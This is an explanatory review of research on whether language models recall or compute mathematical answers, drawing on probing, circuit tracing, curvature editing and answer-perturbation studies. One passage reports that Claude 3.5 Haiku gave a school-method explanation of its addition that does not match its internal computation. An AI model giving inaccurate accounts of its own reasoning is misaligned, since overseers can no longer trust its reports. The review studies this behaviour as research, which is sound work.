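Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated all of their training text, so they knew what it contained. They used a program to write school word problems about quantities that depend on each other. In one, each dance studio has 17 daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of the two. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers start again from 0 after 22, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The sentences come in random order, and some describe quantities irrelevant to the question.

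The researchers trained a model with about 100 million parameters, similar to GPT-2, only on these problems and their solutions. The harder training set had solutions of up to 21 operations. At that length there are at least 90 trillion solution patterns, far too many for the model to store, and the researchers kept the patterns used in testing out of the training set. The model solved 99% of new problems of the lengths it had trained on. It also solved problems of up to 32 operations, though accuracy fell to around 80% on the longest.

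Its solutions almost never included an unnecessary step. To write such a solution, the model has to identify the necessary quantities before it starts. Ye and colleagues tested for this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict one fact from the internal states of the frozen model. Probes applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, correctly classified whether a quantity was necessary 99.6% of the time on 21-operation problems and 95.5% on 32-operation ones. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, so the information came from the model's training.

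A probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The model's mistakes provide some evidence that it does. Wrong solutions often computed a quantity too early, and in about half of these cases a probe had already wrongly classified that quantity as necessary and ready to compute. A 16-layer model also solved longer problems than a 4-layer model twice its size, as one would expect if each layer adds a stage of planning.

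Next-token training can therefore teach a small model to plan, given enough correct solutions in one format. Ye and colleagues do not claim that this extends to large models or harder mathematics, and Minerva's training text was quite different and included unchecked solutions. Small models can also fail on longer problems, and those that Zhang and colleagues trained scored near zero on the longest ones before reinforcement learning.

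### How a model adds two numbers

Ye and colleagues deliberately kept arithmetic out of their study, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced it in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a replacement model that imitates parts of Haiku with 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features activated which others as the model completed "36+59=".

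The calculation of 36 + 59 ran along two paths at once. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

The second path works like an entry in a memorised addition table. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so a model can store the whole table and still use it for sums it has never seen. The feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There it helped the model predict the year, 1995, which is the volume number added to 1959. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A model that had only memorised the citation should not change its answer in this way.

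When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but no such procedure appears in its features. A model's explanation of its own calculation can therefore be wrong, which makes it harder to judge reasoning by the written steps, as Nwadike and colleagues recommend. They propose that evaluators check both whether the steps are valid and whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

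Lindsey and colleagues found that their tracing method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The replacement model is also imperfect, so the experiments that change Haiku itself are stronger evidence.

In a second study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters uses the same addition mechanism for several tasks. The mechanism is in layer 18. The model represents a number by its positions on several circles, which record the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 6 and 8, it adds the remainders separately on each circle. Together, the results, such as 0 for division by 2 and 4 for division by 10, identify 14.

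Llama finds the month six months after August with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition. It turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Goodfire tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) by copying internal states from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model answered 14. Goodfire also changed the month Llama gave by moving the sum around the circles that represent it inside the model, but had to make the signals many times stronger than normal. Goodfire calls its account incomplete.

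Earlier researchers found such circles in GPT-J, the model whose accuracy varied greatly with how often numbers appeared in its training data. A model can therefore have a general method and still be strongly affected by frequency, perhaps because the method is less precise for numbers that appeared less often. These studies mostly trace sums of small numbers and don't explain how Minerva added 10-digit numbers.

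### Removing what a model uses to recite

Another way to separate recall from reasoning is to damage the parts of a model that support recall and see what else fails. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this with OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They looked at curvature, which is how sharply the model's loss rises when its parameters change in a given direction. Average curvature is high in directions the model uses for many texts and low in directions that matter only for one memorised passage, because changes in those directions have little effect on other texts.

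The researchers split the parameters in three of the model's 32 layers into components and estimated the curvature of each as

Πᵢⱼ = λᵢ × μⱼ

where μⱼ measures how strongly the component's input pattern occurs across ordinary text, and λᵢ how sensitive the loss is to its output. They kept the components with the highest values until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The model had recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards it recited 3.4%. The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

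| Task | Score after the edit as a share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one GSM8K problem, the edit changed only the model's final addition. The problem asks for the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote the same solution up to 20 + 80 + 160, but the original correctly answered 260 and the edited model answered 220.

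Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised machinery that the model rarely uses for other text. Their results fit both explanations, because the edit removes anything the model rarely uses on ordinary text, which would include a precise adding mechanism like the one in Llama. The edit also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but hardly harmed its logical reasoning.

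A similar edit to Minerva would therefore not show how much of its MATH score came from recited solutions. Its score would probably fall even on problems it had never seen, because it did all its arithmetic without a calculator. The results do suggest that choosing the right steps and carrying them out depend on partly different parts of a model. This supports Ivanova and colleagues' argument that arithmetic slips on altered GSM8K problems need not be failures of reasoning.

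### Right answers without written working

Some models give the right answer before they have written any reasoning. They could have recalled it or computed it internally. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, using three Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They cut off each model's reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. They tested the models on 250 GSM8K problems and the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, in 11 languages.

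With no reasoning at all, the largest model got about 20% of the GSM8K problems right in English, French and Chinese. To measure how much the models could do before writing the answer down, the researchers combined accuracy with how often the correct answer already appeared in the text:

LRS = ∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here r is the share of its reasoning that the model has written so far, a(r) is its accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that were already visible in the text. The largest model scored 0.53 in English on GSM8K but only 0.06 on AIME.

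To tell recall from hidden computation, Liu and colleagues took the GSM8K problems that a model had solved without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem so that the answer should change, and checked whether the model still gave the original answer. Separately, they reworded each problem without changing its answer. The table gives the English results, again with ten attempts per problem.

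| Model | Old answer after a number changed: no reasoning | Old answer after a number changed: with reasoning | Right after rewording: no reasoning | Right after rewording: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the models memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them. The figures for how often the models gave the old answers are upper limits on recall, because about 10% of the changed problems had the same answer as before. A model that doesn't repeat the old answer may still get the new one wrong, and the published figures don't include how often the models got it right. The rewording test is also weak evidence of computation, because a model can recognise a familiar problem in new words. Recall is a serious possibility because the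 models are built on Qwen2.5, the family that could complete many MATH-500 questions from their first words.

The low AIME scores fit an argument by Nwadike and colleagues that a model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps without writing, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token. A long problem needs more steps, which the model can take only by writing intermediate results and reading them back.

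Minerva also answered without written working for its single-answer scores on MMLU-STEM. It may have computed some of those answers internally and recalled others from memory. Lewkowycz and colleagues altered only MATH problems, so their test doesn't help to distinguish the two.
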